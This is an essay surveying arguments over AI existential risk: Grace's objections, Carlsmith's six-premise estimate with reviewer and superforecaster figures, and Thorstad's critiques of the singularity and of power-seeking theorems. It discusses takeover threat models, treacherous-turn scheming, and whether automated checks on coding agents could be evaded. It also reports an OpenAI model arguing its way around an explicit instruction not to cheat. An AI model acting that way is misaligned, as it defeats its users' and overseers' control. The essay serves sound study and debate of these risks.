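Grace doubted that individual intelligence explains why humans dominate other animals. She thought our power came mostly from sharing and accumulating discoveries over generations. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. If individual intelligence brings so little power by itself, an AI system slightly smarter than any human shouldn't be expected to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptionally gifted mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

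AI systems can read much of what humans have recorded, and Grace guessed that they would be better than people at absorbing information and working together. This objection therefore suggests that an AI system's power would depend a lot on its place in society, including whether it has legal rights and whether anyone pays it, rather than that AI would be weak. She expected AI systems to sell their work rather than accumulate private technology, and the proceeds would probably go to their owners.

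She had several other reasons for expecting a smaller advantage than people feared:

- Humans will have AI tools as well. In late 2022 an independent AI artist would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human using the latest image generator.
- People can't verify what an AI system wants, so they have a reason not to give it important work even when it does that work well.
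- Some tasks leave little room for improvement. Nobody can beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe, and AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because weather is chaotic.
- Intelligence doesn't reliably beat other advantages. Elephants don't rule gnats, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average.

The comparison of incomes is less reassuring than it looks, because an AI system might exceed the smartest human by far more than the smartest human exceeds the average. Grace expected this objection and responded with the example of chess. The best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart, which is wide compared with the gap between amateurs and a program that moves at random. However, chess ratings also reflect years of practice, so they are poor evidence of how much humans differ in general intelligence.

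Her objection about the effort and resources required is harder to dismiss. Grace used her own wish for good romance as an example. Taking over the universe would no doubt help with that, but she had never seriously considered it because it would take so much effort and so many resources. An AI system might need less of both than she would, but the argument requires the difference to be large enough to turn a laughable plan into the best one available. She didn't think anyone had shown that, or had established how much of the world's thinking AI would do at first or how fast a cycle of AI improving AI would run.

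Jenner and Treutlein mostly addressed a different question from Grace's. She had defined superhuman systems as somewhat more capable than the most capable human. Their argument didn't require such a system to be able to overpower everyone, because they expected people to keep building stronger ones until one could. They argued that it doesn't matter if AI has little room to improve on humans at tic-tac-toe, as long as it has plenty at taking over the world. They also thought AI would become better at attacking than people would be at defending.

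This turns many of her objections into reasons to expect a later takeover. She had more or less allowed for that, writing that AI systems might eventually take power if nothing else changed. But a delay can also affect the outcome, because society may change in the meantime. One commenter compared AI systems to soldiers, whose weapons have become vastly more powerful over the centuries. But a lone soldier still can't take over even a small city, and coups often fail because the plotters can't rely on one another. Humans might similarly get better at controlling AI, partly by using some AI systems to watch others, and the ability an AI system needs for a takeover would then keep rising.

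One of the pair agreed that their response hadn't dealt with this well. A lot now depends on whether AI systems would collude, which might be easy for copies of the same system, and on whether progress is too fast for society to adapt. The same reply also relied on Christiano's slow failure, in which humans might still own the whole economy on paper. The commenter wasn't sure this would be worse than the present, when ordinary people already deal with large companies and governments that are smarter than they are.

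### Corporations

Grace had made the comparison with companies herself near the end of the essay, where she repeated the standard argument with "corporation" in place of "AI system". In this version, corporations are goal-directed because that is profitable. Nobody knows how to give one exactly the right goal, and a company whose only goal is to maximize revenue may serve its customers for a while before doing serious harm. Corporations can also do things that no single human can. If the argument worked as it stood, corporations should be about to take permanent control of the future, but almost nobody who worries about their power expects that.

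Jenner and Treutlein answered that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than the rest of humanity. It has relatively few people, who only partly share the same aims and are hard to coordinate. Other readers added that employees can refuse to do terrible things and that large conspiracies tend to leak. AI systems might not have these limits, especially if developers can run thousands of copies of one system that share information quickly and all have the same goal.

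These differences are real and make the comparison poor evidence that AI will be safe. But Grace had listed much the same differences and pointed out that the original argument left them out. Anyone who relies on them has to add and support another premise, such as that AI systems will coordinate far better than people do. So she was right that the short argument was incomplete, even if someone can complete it. The comparison can also support concern about AI, because corporations are building it. If advanced AI destroys us, a warning made in 1500 that companies would eventually do so will have been correct.

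### Grace's pictures and the AI agents of 2026

When Grace described a safer world, she was writing about systems that outperform the best humans, so she wasn't forecasting any particular year. The agents people use in 2026 are still a useful early test because several of the pressures she wrote about already apply to them.

In one scenario Grace imagined, most demand is for AI like GPT or the image generator DALL-E as they were in 2022, which turned an input into an output without trying to accomplish anything. Programming has instead moved toward agents. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with activity from coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, average 20 hours a week with it. Grace accepted that a good deal of agency would be profitable, but this scenario included too little of it.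 Other parts of the scenario have held up better. She imagined that training would never produce an agent by surprise, and the spread of coding agents doesn't contradict that, because companies built them on purpose.

In another picture, AI systems pursue many kinds of objectives but "rarely do anything shocking or galaxy-brained". A 2026 post on the EA Forum, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, describes how an OpenAI model in a group of agents reasoned its way around an explicit instruction not to cheat or use the internet. The writer concluded that power-seeking no longer seemed theoretical. Such cheating suggests that agents may not keep to the methods their users expect. But it doesn't make the model a zealous maximizer, since an agent can cheat at one task without having any plan for the rest of the world.

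Grace imagined that distrust would lead people to give sensitive jobs to humans with less agentic tools, unless an agent was hugely better. In coding, at least, distrust has become less of an obstacle to using agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes replacing user approval of each action with an automated check that lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. The company extended this change to most Claude apps that autumn. In Anthropic's tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than human review did. The check is there because people still don't fully trust the agent, but they have responded by adding software and continuing to use agents. Grace didn't seem to expect distrust to be so easy to deal with. It is unclear whether an automated check would also stop a much more capable agent that was trying to get past it.

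Grace's picture of AI without wages, property or votes is the closest match to today's AI. Anthropic, for example, keeps the money from Claude subscriptions. But she also imagined that AI would have little weight in almost anyone's decisions, and an agent that works for hours without asking permission already makes many small decisions for its user, even though it has no money of its own.

### A reasonable concern

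Grace ended the essay by guessing that enough of the uncertainties might turn out badly for existential risk from AI to be "a reasonable concern", but she didn't see how anyone could come to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. She was skeptical of very high estimates rather than of the danger itself. A reader who put the risk at about 80% suggested listing everything that might stop each of her pictures of a safe world from coming true, which could make catastrophe look overwhelmingly likely after all. But the pictures are alternatives, and a long list of obstacles to each one doesn't show that they would all fail together.

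The essay was partly preparation for a set of reference pages at AI Impacts. One of these, *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, calls the standard argument "suggestive but not watertight". In August 2024, Grace and Young's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* listed it with nine others and gave counterarguments to each. The list includes Grace's objections about corporations and human culture. Several of the other arguments don't require AI systems to have bad goals. For example, powerful AI might help someone invent a catastrophic weapon, or let one group impose a future that everyone else would hate. The ten can't simply be added together because some of them, as Grace and Young noted, describe the same disaster in different terms.

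By 2026 Grace was making the case for AI risk herself. *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (Grace, 2026) bases that case on three premises: people will build AI that does everything better than humans, they will make it into agents that do what they want, and they won't make those agents want the right things. She still thought it would be unusual for humanity to lose because one AI system deliberately wiped it out. AI could instead take our resources and influence by the methods people already use on each other, such as earning more, investing better and winning arguments. In 2022 she had hoped that low status and a lack of wages might hold AI back, but she now thought it implausible that unemployable humans could still do well at politics and persuasion.

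The change is smaller than it looks, because AI that is better than humans at everything is a much stronger assumption than AI somewhat smarter than the smartest human. In *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes*, Grace (May 2026) said she was thrilled with a journalist's podcast version of her case. Neither piece gives a probability, so they don't show whether her estimate had risen since 2022.

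## Joe Carlsmith's estimate and the reviewers who put it far lower

Garfinkel had complained in 2020 that many of the newer arguments for AI risk amounted to a couple of blog posts. In April 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher working at Open Philanthropy, made the case at much greater length in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He relied less than earlier writers on a sudden jump in ability, a single system that dominates the world, or AI that maximizes a utility function. He also gave a probability for each step of his argument, so that people who disagreed with him could say which steps they disputed.

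Carlsmith's argument is about what he called APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans based on a model of the world that includes a reasonably accurate account of what they could do with power over people. He considered the period up to 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether he was right.

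| Premise | What it claims will be true by 2070 | Probability, if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | APS systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
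| High-impact failures | Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5% and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking disasters that don't fit all six premises. The figure excludes disasters caused by people misusing AI that does what they want.

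Carlsmith was least sure about alignment difficulty. He expected perfect alignment to be very hard, but the premise only covers systems that would seek power in situations they actually encounter. Training hard against visible power-seeking might remove a lot of it, and ordinary testing should catch many of the remaining failures. But a system might hide its aims, or a company might use a system it didn't trust because its rivals were doing the same.

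The 40% for disempowerment is also a compromise. A trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the end of human control. Carlsmith thought people might respond to failures on that scale with recalls, laws or even bans, and noted that they had held back from human cloning and built less nuclear power after accidents. But fixing one failure doesn't help much if nobody has solved the underlying technical problem and the next systems are stronger.

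### How far the total moves

Halving each of Carlsmith's six probabilities divides his total by 64, to about 0.08%. Subtracting 20 percentage points from each premise gives about 0.4%, while adding 20 points to each, capped at 100%, gives about 26%. These last two totals differ by a factor of about 70, but neither requires a very unusual opinion about any one premise, except perhaps the final premise.

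Carlsmith tried something similar on himself. His low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave totals of about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 it was above 10%. He also had more general doubts, because detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong and the friends and colleagues he talked to most about AI risk were "heavily selected" for being worried about it. He tried to allow for both problems but didn't claim to have a good method.

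### The reviews

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith published the reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), replied to some of them, and added more reviews as they came in. Garfinkel's review, *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), was one of the first. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2021), who called himself "less steeped in the AI debate", answered the same questionnaire. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, sent *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Carlsmith noted in a later version of the post that an academic economist had also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public.

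This table gives each reviewer's total and the premise on which they differed most from Carlsmith, measured as a ratio.

| Reviewer | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | Largest difference (reviewer's figure, then Carlsmith's) |
|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | over 77% | Catastrophe once misaligned systems are in use: 95%, 20% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | Disempowerment: 95%, 40% |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Disempowerment: 80%, 40% |
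| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Alignment difficulty: 65%, 40% |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | Alignment difficulty: 70%, 40% |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | High-impact failures: 40%, 65% |
| David Wallace | 2% | Timelines: 10%, 65% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | High-impact failures: 10%, 65% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Timelines: 25%, 65% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | Alignment difficulty: 15%, 40% |
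| Anonymous computer scientist | under 0.001% | Disempowerment and catastrophe: both far below 1%, against 40% and 95% |
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Alignment difficulty: 0.1%, 40% |

The reviewers' median estimate is a little under 3%, so Carlsmith was less of an outlier than the lowest figures suggest. But Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so their estimates aren't a poll of experts. Although Soares and Thorstad read the same report, Soares's estimate is more than three million times Thorstad's.

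Part of the disagreement was about how soon APS systems would arrive, and the spread of AI agents since then has made the more skeptical answers look dated. Anyone who now considers the first premise certain can divide each total by the probability originally assigned to that premise. Carlsmith's 5% becomes about 8%, Aschenbrenner's 0.5% becomes 2%, and Garfinkel's 0.4% becomes 1.4%. The estimate from Wallace, a philosopher of physics, looks skeptical at 2% but rises to 17%, well above Carlsmith's. Even these adjusted figures are probably too low. Aschenbrenner, for example, expected APS systems to come well after other very capable AI, and some of his optimism about alignment depended on that extra time.

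### Would misaligned systems seek power?

Garfinkel said his most important disagreement with Carlsmith was over how difficult alignment is, and he found instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report. Carlsmith had argued that an APS system that misbehaves because its objectives are wrong will probably also seek power in some situations. Garfinkel repeated his earlier point that little can be inferred about the objectives training produces from the dangers of most *possible* objectives, and he added two examples.

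He imagined training a robot not to hurt people and not to use fire exits. Its trainers penalize anything close to violence, but the training building has just one fire exit, so the robot learns only to avoid that door. In a new building it walks through the fire exits and still hurts nobody, so it is misaligned but isn't seeking power.

His other example was a toy car that can either start its engine or stay still. Starting the engine opens up a huge number of routes, so almost any goal about where the car goes is a reason to start it. But if people consistently give the car negative feedback for starting, it will soon learn to stay still. Giving it more speeds to choose from would make starting even more useful without making the lesson harder to learn. So power's usefulness for most goals doesn't show how hard it is to train a system not to take it.

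However, the car doesn't plan, and Garfinkel thought planning might make a real difference, though he was unsure how much. He left open whether an AI that kills everyone is like a plane that crashes, which is a natural way for planes to fail, or like a pair of pants that explodes, which a sensible manufacturer wouldn't make by accident.

Carlsmith replied that he worried more about good behavior with bad reasons behind it than about people rewarding visibly bad behavior. This is Bostrom's treacherous turn, with an account of how training might lead to it. A system trained to do science might come to want knowledge above all else, and behave well only until nobody can stop it. Rewarding its good behavior would then reinforce the scheming. Carlsmith admitted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story", and one of his main reasons for hope was Garfinkel's suggestion that trainers might simply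 remove the desire for power. Garfinkel's examples don't cover a system that understands its training and plans around it. But Carlsmith's reply mostly described how training could produce such a system, and he still had to show that it would tend to do so.

Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, pressed the same point much harder. His 0.1% for alignment difficulty lowers the total by a factor of 400 compared with Carlsmith's, and his 0.5% for disempowerment lowers it by another factor of 80. His review asked for more positive argument for instrumental convergence. He returned to the report in parts 6 to 8 of "Exaggerating the risks", a series on his blog about risk estimates he considers inflated, and his main objection was again that Carlsmith had not argued enough for the premise on power-seeking. (He has since extended the criticism to other leading defenses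 of the idea, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026).)

The objection has force because Carlsmith's argument requires more than the claim that power is useful. More money would help most people with almost anything they want to do, but very few rob banks to get it. His argument for catastrophe requires AI systems to seek power despite human resistance, and on a scale that could disempower everyone.

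Still, a gap in an argument is a reason to be unsure of its conclusion, and Thorstad's 0.1% is a very confident estimate. Someone who finds the case for power-seeking weak could reasonably stay near Carlsmith's 40%, which already makes the premise more likely false than true. To go as low as Thorstad, they would need positive evidence that power-seeking is easy to prevent, or a prior belief that claims of this sort are almost always false. Garfinkel's examples are some evidence that it is easy to prevent, and he gave 15%.

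### Could people stop it?

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. He expected serious accidents, perhaps on the scale of climate change, but thought people would keep them from growing into a takeover. If he had used Carlsmith's timelines, his total estimate would have been about 1.3%.

Aschenbrenner argued that the world already contains powerful agents with bad aims, and that they hold one another in check. His main example was China, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. A dangerous AI would similarly face rival AI systems, many of them built for defense. It would also need computing power, which people can cut off physically. He suggested having the US Navy stop chip shipments, or destroying data centers with missiles.

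Carlsmith answered that rivals can check one another without leaving any power to those too weak to compete. Humans compete with one another, for example, but this hasn't given chimpanzees any control over their future. He also didn't think AI systems would have to conspire. If nobody knows how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one, and people may not be able to trust any of them to fight the others. As for the data centers, running a trained system takes far less computing power than training it, and the system might hide or persuade people to protect it.

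This is a good reply to the comparison with China, a country of humans. It is weaker against the idea that people could use imperfect AI systems to hold off worse ones for a while. Carlsmith agreed that this might happen but called it a temporary fix. A temporary fix could be enough if researchers used the time to solve alignment.

Aschenbrenner also gave only a 50% chance that disempowerment would be a catastrophe. He reasoned that people would fight hard against a monstrous AI, so one that did take over would probably have only slightly wrong goals. For example, it might maximize GDP and neglect opera. Carlsmith thought that in most such cases people would lose power because they couldn't hold on to it, no matter how much they objected. Aschenbrenner may also have counted part of his doubt twice. He said his 20% for disempowerment mostly covered the catastrophic kind, so his 50% should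 have been closer to 100% and his total closer to 1%.

Soares expected people to respond far less competently. He agreed with Carlsmith that the risk was at least 5%, but called that number "much too low". He gave 85% for timelines, 95% for something like alignment difficulty, and 95% for catastrophe once misaligned systems are in use, which multiply to about 77%. Carlsmith's appendix has a similar three-step version, with 65%, 35% and 20%, so the largest gap between them is in the last step. Soares thought few AI systems would be strong enough to cause a trillion-dollar disaster and still weak enough for people to stop, so people might never get a useful warning, and he didn't expect them to make good use of one if they did.

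### The superforecasters

In September 2022 the forecasting company Good Judgment collected answers to nearly the same questionnaire from 21 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in short-range forecasting. It classed ten of them as AI experts. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, prompted the project, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed. Carlsmith described the exercise in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023).

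The 21 superforecasters worked alone at first. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined. The final figures are the medians of everyone's last forecasts as of May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
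| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their final medians multiply to a 42% chance that people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to build, compared with 21% from Carlsmith's figures. So most of them did not share Garfinkel's and Thorstad's main objection. Like Aschenbrenner, they expected people to contain the damage. They put the combined probability of high-impact failures and disempowerment at about 1%, compared with Carlsmith's 26%.

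Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but didn't move far toward their total. Few of their written arguments persuaded him, and he wasn't sure how much to trust their record on questions that run for decades. He had also already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he did. He thought the last premise was largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill doesn't help much. That is fair, but it makes little difference here, because replacing their 40% with his 95% raises the product of their medians only from 0.2% to 0.5%.

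The same group separately gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. This doesn't contradict their 1% estimate, because the question covers another 130 years and any route to disaster. But it suggests that some of their optimism was about when a catastrophe might happen.

### Does a long chain make the answer too low?

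Yudkowsky makes the opposite complaint, which he calls the "multiple stage fallacy". A writer splits an event into many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a reassuringly small number. People tend to avoid figures as high as 98%, so every extra stage lowers the answer. They also find it hard to judge each stage as if the earlier ones had already happened.

For example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the world is incompetent about AI. An incompetent world has a 90% chance of failing at each of two stages, and a competent one has a 10% chance. Each stage then has a 50% chance of failure overall, and a careless forecaster multiplies the two to get a 25% chance that both fail. But if the first stage fails, the world is probably incompetent, and the chance of a second failure rises to 82%. The correct chance that both fail is 41%. With six stages the error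 can be much larger.

Soares and Lifland also objected that Carlsmith lists what must go wrong for people to lose control, when he could equally have listed what must go right for them to keep it. If survival takes six successes and each has a 90% chance, humanity's chance of surviving is only 53%.

Carlsmith had anticipated much of this. He agreed that catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false, which makes his total a lower bound. But he pointed out that some events require many things to happen, and that an argument with only one or two premises can hide them. He redid the estimate with three premises and then in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and got about 5% each time. This is weak evidence, as he more or less admitted, because he already knew what answer the six premises gave.

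The forecasters' answers are a better check, because some forecasters gave a total risk that doesn't match the product of their own probabilities for the six premises. One AI expert among the superforecasters put the total at 15%, but that person's probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Another put it at 5%, with probabilities that multiply to less than 0.01%. Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%. The median probabilities multiply to 0.2%, also below the median total of 1%, although a product of medians needn't match anyone's view.

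If multiplying the steps gives a different total from guessing it directly, the mismatch doesn't show which number is wrong, since someone who guesses directly may overlook a necessary step. Garfinkel, at least, came to suspect the step-by-step method. His 0.4% was the product of his answers, and he later wrote that he was surprised by its size because he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent at the time. That guess is about five times higher, but still less than half of Carlsmith's 5%.

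## Philosophers on the intelligence explosion and power-seeking

In reviewing Carlsmith's report, Thorstad had asked for more argument that AI systems would seek power. He and several other philosophers examined that claim and the older idea of an intelligence explosion in academic papers, and effective altruists funded much of the work. Thorstad recalled in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* (2025) that the movement mostly funded the postdoctoral post he took at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2020. J. Dmitri Gallow drafted *Instrumental Convergence?* during a philosophy fellowship run by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, and Elliott Thornley held the same fellowship before moving to the Oxford institute. Several of the resulting papers attacked arguments that had helped make AI a priority.

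### The growth assumption

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, granted for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI might approach the human level. He doubted that AI systems able to improve their successors would then advance at an accelerating rate until they were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He called the growth assumptions scientifically implausible in the working paper and "undersupported" in the later journal version, a claim that is easier to defend.

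Even exponential growth may be too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. A 1960 model of world population was also hyperbolic, and it implied that the population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

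Thorstad argued that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gave four reasons to expect AI progress to slow down:

- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only by increasing their research effort about 18 times.
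- A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Mines, power supplies and chip factories also take time to build.
- Hardware has physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them risks overheating the chip.
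- Performance grows more slowly than computing power. In a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and modeling oil reservoirs.

The objection that ideas are getting harder to find is weaker than it looks, because better AI would also do more research. Suppose each doubling of AI ability doubles the amount of research AI systems do in a month. If the next doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, it will take three-quarters as long, so progress will speed up. If it needs three times as much, it will take 50% longer. The 18-fold increase in chip research works out at only about 14% more effort for each successive doubling. That wouldn't stop an explosion by itself, and Thorstad acknowledged that many models of an explosion already include diminishing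 returns.

His case therefore depends more on whether AI that is twice as capable does twice as much useful research. Bottlenecks are a good reason to doubt this, since a faster researcher may still have to wait for experiments and new chips. But a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into a year, which could be dangerous even if it isn't a singularity.

The evidence from games is harder to interpret. In chess, every extra 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. It is unclear whether the rating or the odds better represents intelligence. Thorstad can fairly reply that advocates have the same problem. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and anyone who says computers became 33 million times more intelligent has to explain what that means.

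### Chalmers and Bostrom

The philosopher David Chalmers had defended the singularity hypothesis in 2010 with the proportionality thesis, which holds that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average human allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average human designed nothing important. Thorstad replied that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objected that it confuses intelligence with a talent for designing computers, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

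Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* was more detailed. He started from this relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given improvement takes. Bostrom supposed that an AI system contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence, I, and that recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I. If human effort stays constant, and I = 1 marks the point where the system contributes as much as its human designers, then

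dI/dt = k × (1 + I) × I

Bostrom assumed that human effort alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, which fixes k. Once the system contributes too, its intelligence doubles within 7.5 months of reaching I = 1 and becomes infinite within 18. If recalcitrance stayed constant instead, growth would be only exponential.

The explosion in this model therefore depends on improvements getting easier. To support that assumption, Bostrom cited the history of computing, supposing that capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad pointed out that effort had risen a great deal and that hardware capacity isn't intelligence. Some of Bostrom's other examples were plausible but ordinary, such as an AI that absorbs the entire Library of Congress. Humanity already has that knowledge, and it has advanced us only to a limited degree.

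Thorstad's answers to these two defenses succeed, but they don't show that rapid self-improvement is impossible, and he didn't claim they did. They also don't refute arguments that assume slower progress. Thorstad welcomed attempts by Carlsmith and others to argue for AI risk without assuming a singularity, but said these writers must work harder to show both that AI could overpower everyone and that people should act now rather than leave the problem to a better-informed generation.

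In the 2025 interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad complained that some people now defend a "weak" singularity, in which AI reaches roughly human ability without accelerating growth, and say that this was all they ever meant. He is right that this is a different claim, but a weak singularity may still be enough for a catastrophe, and Carlsmith tries to show how in his report. Thorstad also mentioned that Epoch AI, a research group, and people at Open Philanthropy had built models that conflict with his, although he heard the other replies more often.

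### AI that does AI research

The spread of coding agents makes the first stage of an intelligence explosion look less speculative than it did in 2022, because much of AI research is programming.

However, the share of the work that AI does doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. If AI did a quarter of a laboratory's research instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research as a whole would go only about 1.33 times as fast. The real effect could be larger if AI also helped with the work that people lead, or smaller if everyone was waiting for the same computers.

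Evidence of an intelligence explosion would have to show successive generations of AI each shortening the time needed to produce the next. A large jump in the share of research that AI does wouldn't be enough. Likewise, a failed attempt to invent something new wouldn't show that AI will stay bad at finding ideas. Thorstad declined to forecast AI progress when asked on Into AI Safety whether the AI boom was a bubble. He noted that skeptics had embarrassed themselves too, by saying AI would never do something that it did six months later.

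### What a power-seeking theorem proves

Even a very capable AI system is much less dangerous if it has no reason to take power. Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why it would have one, and several researchers have tried to prove it mathematically. The best-known results are in a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) explains these results in order to criticize what people infer from them.

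In a small example of how the proof works, a robot stands at a fork. One path leads only to a switch that turns the robot off for good, and the other leads to a corridor with three rooms. The robot stays forever in whichever room it enters.

```
fork
 ├── path ────── off
 └── corridor ─┬─ room A
               ├─ room B
               └─ room C
```

Suppose the robot's reward depends only on where it ends up, and the four endings have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Of the 24 possible assignments, 6 give "off" the highest reward, and only in those does the robot choose to be switched off. In the other 18 it takes the corridor. So three-quarters of the assignments make the robot avoid shutdown, just because three of the four endings aren't shutdown.

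Turner and colleagues define a position's power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there on average if its rewards were uncertain. Suppose the reward for each ending is a random number between 0 and 1. The path to the switch leads to only one ending, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. From the corridor the robot can pick the best of three endings, which averages 3/4. With n rooms the corridor's power would be n/(n + 1), so more options mean more power.

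Turner and colleagues' theorems cover much more complicated environments. Suppose one choice leaves open at least as many possibilities as another, meaning that you can relabel the states so that all of the second choice's possibilities are among the first's. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states favor the first choice as favor the second. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the agent will gather resources at other agents' expense.

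### From keeping options open to catastrophe

Thorstad thought the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim: that many kinds of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. In Turner's sense, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Thorstad noted in his 2026 paper that an agent might use that power to save the whales. A robot that prefers being off to anything else will switch itself off.

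He also reversed the result with an example he called Dreamland, which replaces the off switch with ten sealed rooms. In each room, the robot counts sheep in a slightly different way. Ten of the thirteen endings are now harmless, so the highest reward is in a harmless room in 77% of the possible assignments. If counting endings predicts what AI will do, developers can make it safe by giving it many ways to count sheep. But if a sophisticated AI would see that the ten rooms are practically the same, the number of endings isn't a good guide to its behavior, either here or in the original example.

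A defender can answer that the rooms outside Dreamland are different because an AI that wants to cure diseases or make money has to affect the world, and the sheep in Dreamland can't help it do that, however many there are. This reply is sensible, but it relies on assumptions about what AI systems are likely to want, and the theorem was supposed to make those unnecessary.

Thorstad's objection to the shuffling itself seems to rule out using the theorem as a forecast. He imagines deciding whether to help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values he attaches to these outcomes would make him a criminal, but this doesn't make him likely to become one, because his upbringing didn't assign those values by shuffling. Garfinkel's comparison with airplane windows made the same point without the mathematics. In a 2022 follow-up, Turner and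 Prasad Tadepalli speculated that for most settings of the reward, training advanced agents at scale would tend to make them seek power. But developers don't pick a setting at random, so it still matters how well they can choose.

Thorstad was fairly optimistic about the risk of AI power-seeking. He argued that power-seeking theorems often describe a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. In a 2026 paper, he described asking GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. The answer shows that the model can recognize a terrible plan, but as Ord said, making it care is harder. For example, an OpenAI model was clearly told not to cheat but argued its way around the instruction.

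An earlier theorem, published in 2015 by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, raises the same disagreement. They imagined a superintelligence that moves resources between regions of the universe. It will strip any region it doesn't care about if it can use the resources elsewhere, and even one it does care about if the gain is large enough. Thorstad compared this to his own treatment of coffee beans. He noted that the outcome depends on how much weight the system gives to the region where humans live, and thought it would be "a simple matter" for designers to make that weight large. That is true in the model, where the weight is just a number, but nobody knows how to set such a number directly in a trained AI system, which is a large part of what worries alignment researchers.

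### Random desires and unexploitable agents

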